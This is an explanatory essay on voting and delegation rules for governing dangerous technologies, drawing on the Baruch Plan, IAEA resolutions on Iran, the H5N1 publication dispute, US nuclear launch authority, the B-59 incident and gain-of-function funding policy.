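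In a speech in March 1947, Gromyko objected to majority rule because the majority on the control body might make one-sided decisions and the Soviet Union could not count on that majority's goodwill, according to a newspaper report, *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed*. He also objected to letting the body interfere in a country's economic life. This concern was serious because an authority that owned uranium mines and managed nuclear plants would have affected much more than weapons.

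The Americans replied that a ban without certain punishment would protect nobody. Baruch pointed out that earlier attempts to simply renounce weapons had failed. Removing the veto would also have exposed the United States to punishment, at least on paper. But a government that can rely on most other members' votes gives up much less by accepting majority rule than one that can't.

The commission's votes supported Gromyko's prediction. On 20 December it approved the plan in principle by ten votes to none, with Poland abstaining and Gromyko withdrawing from the discussion (The Harvard Crimson, *Formula for US Atomic Control Approved*, 1946). Poland then sought unanimous agreement on the final report, and Australia suggested that the two opponents might abstain and list the passages they disliked, but the United States pressed for a vote, according to a cable from the Australian Delegation to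 the United Nations. On 30 December the commission adopted the report, including the ban on vetoes, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946) called it a historic agreement in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*.

But the commission could only make recommendations to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto the proposal to limit the veto. Even without a veto, a treaty would not have bound a country that refused to ratify it. The Security Council asked for a second report in March 1947, but the US Department of Energy judges that the plan had already failed by then. In 1948 the United States itself proposed suspending the commission's work, and a majority of the members agreed. The UN dissolved the commission in 1952, after the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb.

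The voting rule was not the only reason the plan failed. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch's speech, and Gromyko later felt certain that Stalin would never have given it up. Truman refused to eliminate American weapons without guarantees that the Soviet Union could not develop its own, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. A plan that kept the veto might therefore have failed too. Still, ten votes could not replace the consent of the Soviet Union, the only other government then close to building a bomb.

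### The nuclear agency's finding against Iran

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, has a more modest task than Baruch's Authority would have had. Governments keep their own nuclear plants, and the agency's inspectors check that nobody diverts material from them to weapons. A Board of Governors with 35 member countries makes the agency's main decisions. Under the IAEA's statute, each member has one vote and a simple majority decides most questions, including whether a country has broken its inspection agreement. The budget needs a larger majority, two thirds.

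Under the IAEA's *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors*, members who abstain count as not voting, and a tied proposal fails. The Board also can't reconsider a proposal within four months of adopting or rejecting it unless two thirds of those voting agree. A body that decides whether to release a dangerous technology could use a similar limit to stop supporters from reintroducing a proposal until it passes.

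On 12 June 2025 the Board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find that Iran was not complying with its obligations (UN Geneva, 2025). AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025) reports that the other two of the Board's 35 members, Paraguay and Venezuela, were unable to vote. Iran had no vote because it was not on the Board at the time. The Board had already passed five resolutions since 2020 calling for cooperation, mostly over uranium traces that inspectors had found at undeclared sites.

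Because abstentions didn't count, 12 of the 22 votes cast would have been enough to pass the resolution. It won 86% of the votes cast, but only 54% of the whole Board. It would have passed under a rule requiring two-thirds of votes cast, but failed under one requiring two-thirds of all 35 members, or 24 votes. Under consensus, any one of the three opponents (China, Russia and Burkina Faso) could have blocked it.

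Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States later joined in. This sequence is not evidence that the vote caused the attack. Rumours of an Israeli attack were already circulating at the time of the vote, and Iran and the United States had talks planned for that weekend, according to UN Geneva's report of the vote. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day of the vote. Inspectors were due to visit it on 13 June, but the attacks prevented the visit, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026), and in November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was.

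The Board has since passed three more resolutions:

| Date | Decision | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | Iran is in breach of its obligations | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| 20 November 2025 | Iran must comply fully and account for its enriched uranium | 19 | 3 | 12 |
| 10 June 2026 | Iran must declare its remaining enriched uranium and let inspectors verify it | 21 | 3 | 10 |
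| September 2026 | The agency will report Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |

After the second of these votes, Iran cancelled an agreement on how inspections would resume at the bombed sites. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* attributes the cancellation to the resolution. After the September 2026 vote, Iran complained that the Board had again acted without consensus, according to The Express Tribune's *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council*. The statute doesn't require consensus, but the complaint resembles Gromyko's in that an outvoted or excluded country can treat a lawful majority decision as merely the view of its opponents.

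The Board has few ways to enforce a finding. Its statute lets it call on a country to correct a breach, report the country to the Security Council, cut off the agency's assistance and ask for the return of material supplied through the agency. The General Conference, where all members sit, can suspend a persistent offender by a two-thirds vote. These powers would matter most to a country that depended on the agency for nuclear fuel or equipment, but Iran enriched its own uranium. The Security Council can do more, but Russia and China, which voted against all four resolutions, have vetoes there. UN sanctions on Iran had already returned in September 2025 under a separate procedure that those vetoes could not stop.

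In late 2026 International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors still had no access to Iran's main enrichment sites. They had recently visited only the Bushehr power plant, in September, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The agency's last estimate, for 13 June 2025, was that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for up to ten weapons if enriched further. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) reported that on 15 November 2026 Iran's deputy foreign minister ruled out access to the damaged sites until the war that began that February ended for good and Iran's conditions were met. Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026) reported that three days later the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told its Board that the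 agency could not confirm that Iran's programme was peaceful without information and access.

This doesn't prove that Iran has diverted any uranium. Grossi had said in October that the agency had seen no sign of attempts to rebuild the damaged plants. The effect of the votes is also hard to separate from that of two wars. In *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors*, Iran's ambassador, Najafi (2025), blamed the attacks for the situation, and the agency has acknowledged that they created unprecedented circumstances. Majority rule allowed the Board to state its conclusion despite opposition from two great powers, but the inspectors still need Iran to let them in.

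### Two papers on bird flu

A majority decision can also fail to settle a question because the choices change. In 2011 two teams of scientists showed how to make H5N1, a deadly bird flu, spread through the air between ferrets, which catch and transmit flu much as humans do. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam altered the wild virus and then let it evolve in ferrets. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin put an altered H5N1 gene into a milder flu virus. Fouchier wanted to publish in *Science* and Kawaoka in *Nature*.

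The US government, which had funded the work, asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) for advice. The board's 22 voting members came from fields such as biology, medicine, national security and law. They spent more than five weeks on the papers, exchanging hundreds of emails and holding over 24 hours of conference calls, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*. On 21 November they recommended publishing the conclusions but giving the methods and data only to approved scientists and health officials. Michael Osterholm, a public health researcher on the board, argued that nobody could take the details back once they were public.

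At the end of March 2012 the board met again and reversed its advice. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications (NSABB, *Findings and Recommendations*, 2012).

The evidence was part of what changed. Both teams had revised their papers. At a World Health Organization meeting in February, they had also explained that the altered viruses were not necessarily lethal to ferrets, which some board members had not realised. The board also heard a classified briefing and new information about how the virus was evolving in the wild. The majority concluded that neither paper described a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air, and that the mutations might help health officials recognise dangerous strains. The minority thought that Fouchier's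 revised paper did describe such a virus, that somebody could soon misuse the information, and that existing surveillance was too poor to benefit much from it.

The board also now had to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Francis Collins, the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), told members that export controls and other countries' freedom-of-information laws made it impossible to quickly set up a system for sharing the details selectively. Withholding the details might also upset an international agreement on sharing flu samples.

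This could have reversed the result even if nobody had changed their mind about the danger. Suppose, for example, that the 18 people who voted in March had ranked the options like this:

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Withhold the details | Publish everything | Publish nothing |
| 5 | Publish everything | Withhold the details | Publish nothing |
| 6 | Publish nothing | Withhold the details | Publish everything |

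In an invented set of rankings for the 18 voters, withholding the details would beat full publication by 13 votes to 5 and complete suppression by 12 to 6. If withholding were not on the ballot, full publication would beat suppression by 12 to 6, the actual result, even though 13 voters would have preferred to withhold the details. After the real vote, Paul Keim, the board's acting chair, and several other members said they would still have preferred controlled access. Who decides which options are on the ballot can therefore matter as much as the voting threshold.

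If the members had judged independently and each were wrong 15.9% of the time, as in the earlier calculations, the six-vote lead in a 12 to 6 vote would give odds of about 22,000 to 1 that publication was right. But they had all heard the same presentations, which Osterholm complained were one-sided and designed to favour publication, though the NIH official who managed the board disagreed with him. David Relman, a microbiologist who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, said there had been too little time to assess new data. Keim said even the 12 in the majority were uneasy.

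The board's advice was not binding in either round. The health department accepted the first recommendation in December, and the two journals held the papers back while the discussion continued, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*. According to NIH (2012), the health secretary and Collins accepted the second recommendation in April 2012 and informed the journals. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. If the board had split evenly and offered no advice, its own rules would not have prevented the journals from publishing at once.

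The scientists had already made the viruses by then, so the only question left was who would learn the results. According to Osterholm, Fouchier also told the March meeting about a further mutation that made the virus both airborne and deadly. Osterholm expected the board to face the same dispute over the next paper. The board said such information should stay out of the published version. At the same meeting, the government announced a policy requiring its agencies to identify and monitor the risky projects they funded, so that concerns would come up earlier.

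### Who should have a vote, and how much should it count?

In all three cases each voter had one vote, but the bodies differed in how they chose voters and what they could do with the result.

| Body | Who could vote | What it could do itself | Whose cooperation it needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Atomic Energy Commission, 1946 | 12 governments | Recommend a treaty | The Soviet Union, which could veto it |
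| IAEA Board, 2025 | 35 of about 180 member countries | Find a breach, cut off assistance, report to the Security Council | Iran, which controls access to its sites |
| US biosecurity board, 2012 | Appointed experts, 18 of whom took part | Give advice | The US government and two journals |

The body with the least legal power had the most immediate effect. The journals waited for months although nobody had ordered them to, while four resolutions from the Board of Governors could not get an inspector into Isfahan. A few months' delay did the journals little harm, whereas Iran and the Soviet Union believed their security was at stake. A group choosing a voting rule should therefore check whether the people likely to lose the vote could go ahead anyway.

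Countries with equal votes can still have unequal influence over who gets to vote. The IAEA's outgoing Board chooses 13 of the 35 members of the next one, mainly for their advanced nuclear technology, and the General Conference elects the other 22 by region. Advanced countries can therefore stay on the Board year after year while most others take turns. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) describes the arguments behind this arrangement. Belgium, then a major uranium producer, argued that producers had a right to seats because the agency could not exist without their material. India warned in 1956 that a Board dominated by a few industrial countries would create "a colonial situation as bad or worse" than any before. Egypt thought that countries claiming seats for their nuclear expertise should have to prove it.

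Suppliers and advanced countries know more about the technology, and their cooperation makes a decision more effective, but they may profit from selling the technology, and other countries share the risk if it spreads. In 1988, a Board working group tested six formulas for dividing the seats and concluded that no single factor could produce an ideal Board. Another group made some progress in the 1990s on which factors should count, but could not agree on how to weigh them.

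Changing the board's membership has proved much harder than passing resolutions. In 1999 the General Conference approved an expansion to 43 seats, which takes effect only if two thirds of all the agency's members accept it. By 2025, 68 had done so, but growth in the agency's membership had raised the number needed to 120. Twelve countries cannot stand for election because they belong to none of the regional groups, which have no obligation to admit them. Kazakhstan spent about thirty years trying to join one before the Far East group admitted it in late 2025. A country without a group has a stronger complaint than one that loses votes, because it cannot win a seat from which to vote.

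A group could instead give some members more than one vote. But governments seldom agree on whose judgement deserves the extra weight, and weights can shift power more than they appear to. Suppose one of our five laboratories has three votes, the others have one each, and a proposal needs four of the seven votes to pass. The large laboratory's vote then decides the outcome in 14 of the 16 ways the others can vote, while each small one's does so in only 2 of 16, so the large laboratory has seven times a small one's chance of deciding the outcome with only three times the votes.

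Another approach is to require two majorities, one of all members and one of those whose cooperation matters most. The IAEA's statute used a version of this for its own entry into force, which required 18 ratifications, including at least three from among Britain, Canada, France, the Soviet Union and the United States. This ensured that several leading nuclear countries would take part without giving any one of them a veto. If each of the five had independently had an 80% chance of ratifying, there would have been a 94% chance that at least three ratified, but only a 33% chance that all five did. The test-ban treaty requires ratification by every country on its list, and it has still not entered into force.

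On expert panels, the people who know most often have something to gain. The WHO meeting in February 2012 consisted mostly of flu researchers, and it recommended publishing both papers in full while the more mixed American board was still advising against it. But the American board also had conflicts, because some of its members received research money from the NIH, which had funded the experiments and managed the board. Michael Imperiale, a virologist who voted to publish both papers, admitted that the risk of offending a funder had crossed their mind, but said they had voted according to conscience. Anthony Fauci, who headed the NIH institute for infectious diseases, called the idea of retaliation preposterous.

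Excluding every flu researcher would have left the board less able to judge whether the mutations were dangerous. The board could have heard from them as witnesses and given votes only to people whose careers did not depend on the outcome. Keim wanted disinterested reviewers and people from different parts of society to take part in such decisions. Countries where H5N1 was killing poultry also had a stake, and officials in places such as Indonesia saw redaction as a way to withhold information from them. None of those countries had a vote on the American board, although they stood to lose the most if the virus began to spread between people before their health services could recognise it.

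## What happens when one person or a small body decides?

Groups delegate decisions to one person or a small body when a larger group would be too slow. The American biosecurity board took more than five weeks to give its first advice on the bird flu papers, while a president who learns of incoming missiles may have less than ten minutes to decide whether to fire back. Groups also delegate to keep a secret among a few people, or because a few specialists understand the technology far better than everyone else. Company boards also delegate when they leave the release of a product to their chief executive.

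But a group that delegates to one person loses the benefit of several judgements cancelling out one another's errors. In the five-laboratory example, a single delegate is wrong 15.9% of the time and a majority 3.1%. The majority may sometimes decide too late, however, which leaves the technology closed. If wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals are equally bad, and worthwhile and harmful proposals are equally common, a delegate who always answers in time does better once the committee misses more than about 27% of its deadlines. But if a wrongful approval is more than 5.3 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the delegate does worse on average than never going ahead, so the group should keep the committee, however slow it is.

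The delegate's interests may also differ from the group's. Suppose one laboratory would profit from every project and so overestimates each project's value by 0.5. Deciding alone, it would approve a harmful project 30.9% of the time. As one voter among five, it would raise the group's rate of approving harmful projects only from 3.1% to 4.7%.

### Always and never

Nuclear planners want weapons that always work when the proper authority orders their use and never work otherwise. The US Congressional Research Service quotes the Pentagon as saying that the command system should let the president authorise the use of nuclear weapons in a crisis and should prevent unauthorised or accidental use. The two demands conflict, because each extra lock or consent that could stop a rogue officer could also stop a proper order from getting through.

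The United States gave the president sole authority over nuclear weapons partly to keep military commanders from launching them on their own, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The secretary of war and the army's chief of staff approved the written order to bomb Hiroshima in 1945. According to Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, the documents suggest that President Truman had no part in issuing it. Truman took control of any further use that August, and in 1948 the National Security Council made it policy that the president would decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

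The "always" demand is harder to meet with a single decision-maker, since an enemy might kill the president before he can order retaliation. In the 1950s President Eisenhower therefore gave some commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from Washington. This made retaliation more certain, but it also gave more people the power to start a nuclear war by mistake.

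### From the president to the missile crews

Today only the president can order a launch, and nobody else has to consent. Knight-Boyle describes the steps that follow a warning of attack. Satellites detect the heat of missile launches, and ground radars later try to confirm the launches. Officers at the warning centres report how confident they are, and senior officials join an emergency conference. If the threat looks serious enough, they bring in the president, who can choose from a book of prepared strikes, ask for a different plan or wait.

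To order a launch, the president reads out a code from a plastic card, which proves to the military command centre who is speaking. The centre then sends the missile crews an encrypted message of about 150 characters. It contains the plan, the launch time, codes that prove the order is genuine and codes that unlock the weapons. The centre could do all this within about a minute.

The crews work under a two-person rule, so no one may handle a nuclear weapon or its launch controls alone. For land-based missiles, both officers in a crew compare the message with codes from a locked safe, enter the plan, unlock the missiles and turn their keys at the same moment. Five such crews control a squadron of 50 missiles, and two crews are needed to launch them. On a submarine, four officers reportedly have to take part.

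Knight-Boyle points out that six of the ten officers in a squadron could refuse without stopping the launch. If the six made up three crews, the other two crews could still fire. Four refusals would stop the launch if each came from a different crew. If every crew were as likely to refuse as to obey, and decided independently, the missiles would still launch 81% of the time. Requiring only two crews ensures that the missiles can be launched even if an attack has destroyed most of the control centres. This requirement alone would be a weak defence against rogue crews, but they can't unlock the missiles without the codes in the message.

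| Step | Against an unauthorised launch | Against a mistaken order by the president |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites and radars check each other | Little use | Helps if the mistake is a false warning and the president waits |
| Advisers join a conference | Little use | Helps only if the president listens |
| The president reads out a personal code | Strong | None |
| The command centre prepares the message | Strong, because it holds the codes | Staff can ask questions, and must refuse an illegal order |
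| Two officers check the codes and turn keys | Strong | Very little, because the message gives no reasons |
| Two of five crews must act | Some | Little, because three crews can refuse without effect |

Almost all the technical safeguards check whether the order came from the president. The crews couldn't judge from its 150 characters whether the order is wise, and no technical safeguard checks that either.

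### When the order itself is a mistake

A president could give a mistaken order because of a false warning. On 9 November 1979, screens at the American air defence headquarters showed a large Soviet attack because test data had got into the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no sign of an attack. The present system also compares sensors that work on different physical principles.

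An invented example shows why independent evidence matters. Suppose that on any given day there is one chance in a million of a real attack and one in 10,000 of a false alarm. An alarm is then 100 times as likely to be false as real. If a second type of sensor always detects a real attack and wrongly confirms only one false alarm in 1,000, its confirmation makes the odds 10 to 1 that the attack is real. Ten advisers who had seen only the first sensor's data would add almost no evidence. Even at 10 to 1, a president who fired back would have about one chance in eleven of starting a nuclear war by mistake.

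A president who waits for better evidence of an attack risks losing land-based missiles, which might not survive it. This puts pressure on the president to launch them before the attack arrives, and nobody can recall them afterwards. Missiles from Russia could arrive in about 30 minutes, and missiles from a nearby submarine in half that time. But the Congressional Research Service notes that American submarines might survive an attack and bombers could leave their bases early, so the president could choose to retaliate later. Some analysts want to give up the option of a prompt launch for this reason. Others reply that having both options strengthens deterrence, and that a president would be unlikely to treat an ambiguous warning as an all-out attack.

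The other danger is a president who wants to strike first without good reason. In that case there is no ten-minute deadline, and the people who receive the order can slow it down. Robert Kehler, a retired general who commanded US nuclear forces, told Knight-Boyle that officers would ask the president what was happening and call in senior advisers. Officers must refuse an illegal order, such as one that would cause civilian harm out of proportion to any military purpose, but this duty doesn't cover an order that is legal and still a terrible mistake. Even when officers doubt that an order is legal, the Congressional Research Service expects them to discuss it and get it changed more often than refuse it.

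Officials have twice tried to add an informal check. In 1974 the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, was worried by President Nixon's behaviour and told military officials to come to him or the secretary of state if Nixon gave a launch order. In early 2021 the country's most senior general, Mark Milley, told officers in the nuclear chain to call him if such an order came. Neither man had the legal power to stop a launch order. Milley later told Congress that his position was in the chain of communication but not the chain of command. No order came in either case, so nobody knows whether the officers would have waited to consult them.

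### Would a second consent help?

Most reform proposals concern a first strike, because even critics of sole authority tend to accept that a president under nuclear attack has no time to consult Congress. One approach is to require a second official's consent. In 2018 the political scientist Richard Betts and the law professor Matthew Waxman proposed requiring the defence secretary to certify that a first-strike order was genuine and the attorney general to certify that it was legal.

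If the president and one other official each err 15.9% of the time and judge independently, requiring both to agree cuts wrongful approvals to 2.5% but raises wrongful refusals to 29.2%. That is a good trade-off for a first strike, because a wrongful approval could start a nuclear war, while a wrongful refusal usually leaves time to reconsider. The benefit is smaller if both officials rely on the same briefing.

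Requiring a second official's consent also protects better when the president can't choose or replace that official. In 1973 Nixon ordered the attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general refused and resigned, his deputy also refused, and the third official in line carried out the order. If each official has a 16% chance of wrongly agreeing, a president who could try three independent officials in turn would have about a 40% chance of finding one who did.

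A president cannot dismiss Congress, but Congress is slow and its debates are hard to keep secret. A vote on a first strike might warn the target, which could then fire first. Opponents of requiring a vote also worry that it would weaken deterrence. The United States has never ruled out using nuclear weapons first, and some of its allies rely on the possibility that it would do so to stop an invasion. An enemy that expected Congress to refuse might take more risks. Supporters of requiring a vote think a threat that one person could carry out on impulse is dangerous, particularly if it tempts an enemy to strike before the president does.

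The Congressional Research Service lists several bills introduced since the start of 2025. One, the Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act, would forbid a first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike. Another would make it US policy never to use nuclear weapons first. A third would require the defence secretary to notify Congress before carrying out a nuclear order without a declaration of war, but would not let members block the order. None had changed the president's authority by 2026, and any that Congress does not pass before its term ends in January 2027 will lapse. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *President's Power to Use Nuclear Weapons, & More from CRS*, it is also unresolved whether the Constitution allows Congress to limit the president's launch power. In a 2023 poll that Knight-Boyle cites, 61% of Americans said they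 were uncomfortable with the president's sole authority.

### Three officers on a submarine

A story from the Cuban missile crisis seems to show how much a second or third consent can matter. In the popular version, three officers on the Soviet submarine B-59 had to agree before it could fire a nuclear torpedo. Two said yes, and the third, Vasily Arkhipov, prevented a nuclear war by saying no. If that is right, the officers would have fired the torpedo under majority rule, but didn't because the decision had to be unanimous.

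On 27 October 1962, American ships hunting the Soviet submarine B-59 near Cuba dropped small explosive charges to signal it to surface. Their crews did not know it carried a nuclear weapon. The Soviet captains later said they had never received the notice explaining these signals, according to the National Security Archive (2012), a research group at George Washington University. B-59's batteries were almost flat, the heat and bad air were making men faint, and the captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not reach Moscow.

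Three Soviet officers left accounts of what followed. Vadim Orlov, who led B-59's radio intelligence team, gave testimony that appears in the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*. Arkhipov's only known public account, from 1997, is in *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations During the Cuban Missile Crisis*. The National Security Archive (2022) summarises a 2012 interview with Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the submarines.

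| Officer | Where he was | What he said about the order | What he said about the other officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arkhipov | With Savitsky on the conning tower after B-59 surfaced | Described only what a captain might have done | Nothing about a vote or his own role |
| Orlov | On board, but not on the tower | While submerged, Savitsky ordered the nuclear torpedo made ready | Savitsky consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, then surfaced |
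| Ketov | On another submarine | After surfacing, Savitsky called for a dive and the nuclear torpedo | Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back |

Orlov and Ketov disagree about when Savitsky gave the order, and neither describes a vote. In Ketov's version, a signalling officer blocking the narrow stairway delayed Savitsky long enough for Arkhipov to speak, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo. Two other crew members also said Savitsky had called for the weapon, although they had not seen the exchange on the tower. But *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) reported that the other submarine commanders did not believe Savitsky would have given such an order.

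The evidence for a three-officer rule is weaker still. A 2022 press report on the National Security Archive's website, citing the Archive's Russia specialist, Svetlana Savranskaya, says that two other officers would have had to confirm the captain's order. Michael Krepon, an arms control expert, gave a different account in Arms Control Wonk's *Vasili Alexandrovich Arkipov* (2010), in which the three officers had privately agreed that if they couldn't reach Moscow, they would fire only if all of them consented. Krepon warned that oral history is only as reliable as people's memories. A later review, Arms Control Wonk's *Another Book on the Cuban Missile Crisis*, says that the historian Serhii Plokhy's detailed account of the incident does not confirm the vote.

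Other evidence suggests that the formal rule required permission from Moscow. Isachenkov (2002), reporting on a Russian book based on interviews with the submariners, wrote that only the defence minister could authorise a nuclear torpedo. Burr and Blanton report that on a sister submarine, B-130, the officer responsible for the weapon told the captain that nobody could arm it without headquarters' permission. Yet Ketov remembered an admiral telling the captains before they sailed that they could use it if an attack made a hole in the hull. Stricker (2023), in *Cuban Missile Crisis*, adds that a designated officer slept beside each nuclear torpedo and was the only person who carried the keys for loading it. The captain therefore needed at least one other person's cooperation, whatever the rule about consent.

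So the captain, Savitsky, probably wanted to prepare the weapon, and Arkhipov probably helped to calm him. The accounts don't establish that the Soviet navy required three consents, or that Arkhipov cast a deciding vote. If Ketov is right, Arkhipov helped because he stayed on the tower and saw the American signals. A third officer below deck, who knew only that Savitsky thought the submarine was under attack, might have agreed to fire.

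Arkhipov's presence was also partly luck. He was the brigade's chief of staff, and the brigade's commander sailed with Ketov on B-4, according to *In The Depths of the Sargasso Sea*, a memoir by Dubivko, the captain of B-36. Neither Arkhipov nor the commander was aboard B-36 or B-130. Orlov thought an accident was a greater danger than a deliberate launch because the crews were exhausted and the equipment was failing, and no voting rule would have prevented an accident.

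### Who reviews dangerous pathogen research?

Reviewers of a pathogen experiment usually have months to decide, so expertise is a better reason than speed to delegate the decision. But the experts often work for the agency that wants to fund the research, or in the same field as the researchers who want to do it. The US government has moved the decision among several bodies since the dispute over bird flu research.

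In 2014 the US government paused funding for experiments that might make flu and certain coronaviruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017, when the health department introduced a new framework. Staff at the NIH, the main funder, first decided whether a proposal might create a more dangerous version of a potential pandemic pathogen. If they thought so, they sent it to a panel of government experts in the health department. The panel gave advice, and the NIH then decided whether to fund the work.

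The panel reviewed only a handful of experiments, three by 2021, and allowed almost all of them, according to Reason (2025), an American libertarian magazine. Critics took this as evidence that the review was too narrow. A high approval rate alone doesn't prove that, since researchers may not have proposed experiments they expected the panel to reject. The small number of referrals is more worrying, because the panel couldn't correct NIH staff's mistakes about which experiments to refer. Reason says the panel should have reviewed experiments on coronaviruses in Wuhan but never did. The NIH held that the framework didn't cover them, because nobody had shown that the bat viruses could infect humans.

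Scientists in the field had the opposite complaint. Fouchier's and Kawaoka's teams had to stop some of their bird flu research in 2014 and could resume it only after the panel approved their projects, more than four years later. The health department did not announce the approvals, which the public learned of from a 2019 news report in *Science*. Secrecy made it hard for either side to check the panel's reasoning.

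A US policy published in May 2024 was meant to clarify which experiments needed review. Researchers would first identify risky work, their universities would assess it, and the most dangerous proposals would go to the health department or another funding department for further review. This gave more people a chance to notice a danger, but the first step still relied on scientists who wanted to do the experiment. The policy took effect on 6 May 2025, the day after President Trump signed an executive order to replace it. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), who studied how biosafety staff judged the policy, say the government introduced it and then quickly rescinded it.

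The executive order required agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning experiments that make a pathogen more harmful in certain ways. The White House science office had 120 days to write a new policy. Until it did, officials at the funding agencies decided which existing projects the order covered. The NIH suspended dozens of them in the summer of 2025, many more than the expert panel had reviewed in its first several years. The science office approved the new policy on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

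The 2026 policy, now in force, bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and for certain risky research abroad. Earlier rules relied largely on a list of pathogens, but the new policy considers an experiment's possible consequences (Cobb, 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*). It covers seven outcomes, including making an agent spread more easily, weakening the protection from vaccines and recreating an extinct agent, according to Clemson University's *New U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Everyone involved, including the researcher, the institution and the funding agency, must confirm that a project is outside the banned categories before funding or work can start. An independent body will also evaluate potentially dangerous research, according to *United States Government Policy for Stopping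 High-Risk Life Sciences Research* from ASPR, the health department's emergency preparedness office.

| Rule | Who first identifies risky research | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 framework | NIH staff | The NIH, after advice from a health department panel |
| 2024 policy | The researcher, then the university | The funding agency, after a department-level review of the riskiest work |
| May 2025 order | Funding agencies and the scientists they fund | Agency officials, applying the president's ban |
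| 2026 policy | The researcher, the institution and the funding agency | Each must confirm that the ban doesn't apply, with an independent body to evaluate dangerous cases |

Under the 2017 framework, a risky project could go ahead if NIH staff failed to refer it. Now any one of several parties can stop a project by declining to confirm that it is allowed. If three parties judged independently and were each wrong 15.9% of the time, they would wrongly let through 0.4% of banned projects and wrongly stop 40% of permitted ones. In practice, the researcher and the university both want the grant, which makes them more likely to confirm. But under the 2025 order, violators could lose federal research money for up to five years, so a cautious university may refuse even when the experiment is probably allowed.

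These parties also decide a narrower question than the old panel, which could weigh a particular experiment's benefits against its dangers. The researcher, university and agency only decide whether the experiment fits a banned category, because the White House science office has already judged that research in those categories isn't worth the risk. This makes decisions more consistent and harder for an agency with a stake in the research to skew, but if the science office defined the categories badly, everyone who applies the policy correctly will repeat its mistake.

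Supporters say the policy replaces several complicated and subjective rules with one clear standard. Infectious disease experts fear it will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks, according to Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026). The American Society for Microbiology gave a similar warning in Healthcare Purchasing News' *New Policy Ends Federally Supported Gain-of-Function Research*. It is too early to count the projects the policy has wrongly stopped or allowed.

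A funding ban also constrains laboratories most when they need the money. Healthcare Purchasing News reports that the policy may place some duties on privately funded researchers. But a foreign laboratory with its own money and no American partners can do the same experiment without US government approval.

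## Why would a member able to act alone obey the group?

Funding bans and votes do little to restrain members that have their own resources, such as a laboratory with its own money or a government with its own uranium. A member like this might still obey a decision it dislikes out of self-interest, if it would lose more than it gained by defying the group, or out of conscience, if it wants to do good and accepts that the group is more likely to be right.

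### When obedience pays

In *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (2003), Maggi and Morelli asked which voting rule governments should choose when nobody can force them to follow the result. They published the model in the *American Economic Review* in 2006.

In the model, a group votes on a series of joint actions, each of which works only if every member takes part. One example is a pause in risky research. If one of our five laboratories carries on, the pathogen can still escape, so the other four gain little by stopping. A successful pause is worth B to each laboratory, but each loses some research. This loss is less than B for a laboratory that favours the pause, and a larger amount, θ, for one that opposes it.

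An outvoted laboratory that obeys therefore loses θ − B. If it defies the vote, it avoids this loss, but the others stop cooperating with it for good. It complies if

θ − B ≤ U × δ/(1 − δ)

Here U is the average value to a member of each future decision under the rule. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight a member gives to the next decision compared with this one. It is higher if the group decides often and if members expect to stay for a long time. All future decisions together are worth nine times U when δ is 0.9 and four times U when it is 0.8.

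Suppose each of five laboratories is equally likely to favour or oppose a pause, independently of the others. Supporters gain 6 from a successful pause and opponents lose 6. If three votes are enough, a pause passes with three, four or five supporters, and the laboratories together gain 6, 18 or 30. Weighting these gains by their probabilities (10, 5 and 1 in 32) and dividing by five gives an expected gain per laboratory, U, of about 1.13.

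When δ is 0.9, future cooperation is worth about 10.1, so an outvoted laboratory accepts its loss of 6. If δ falls to 0.8, future cooperation is worth only 4.5, which is less than the loss, so the laboratory resumes the work it was outvoted on.

| Rule for imposing a pause | Average value of a decision to each laboratory | Lowest δ at which an outvoted laboratory complies |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 1.13 | 0.84 |
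| Four of five | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| All five | 0.19 | Any |
| One laboratory's director decides | 0 for the other four | None |

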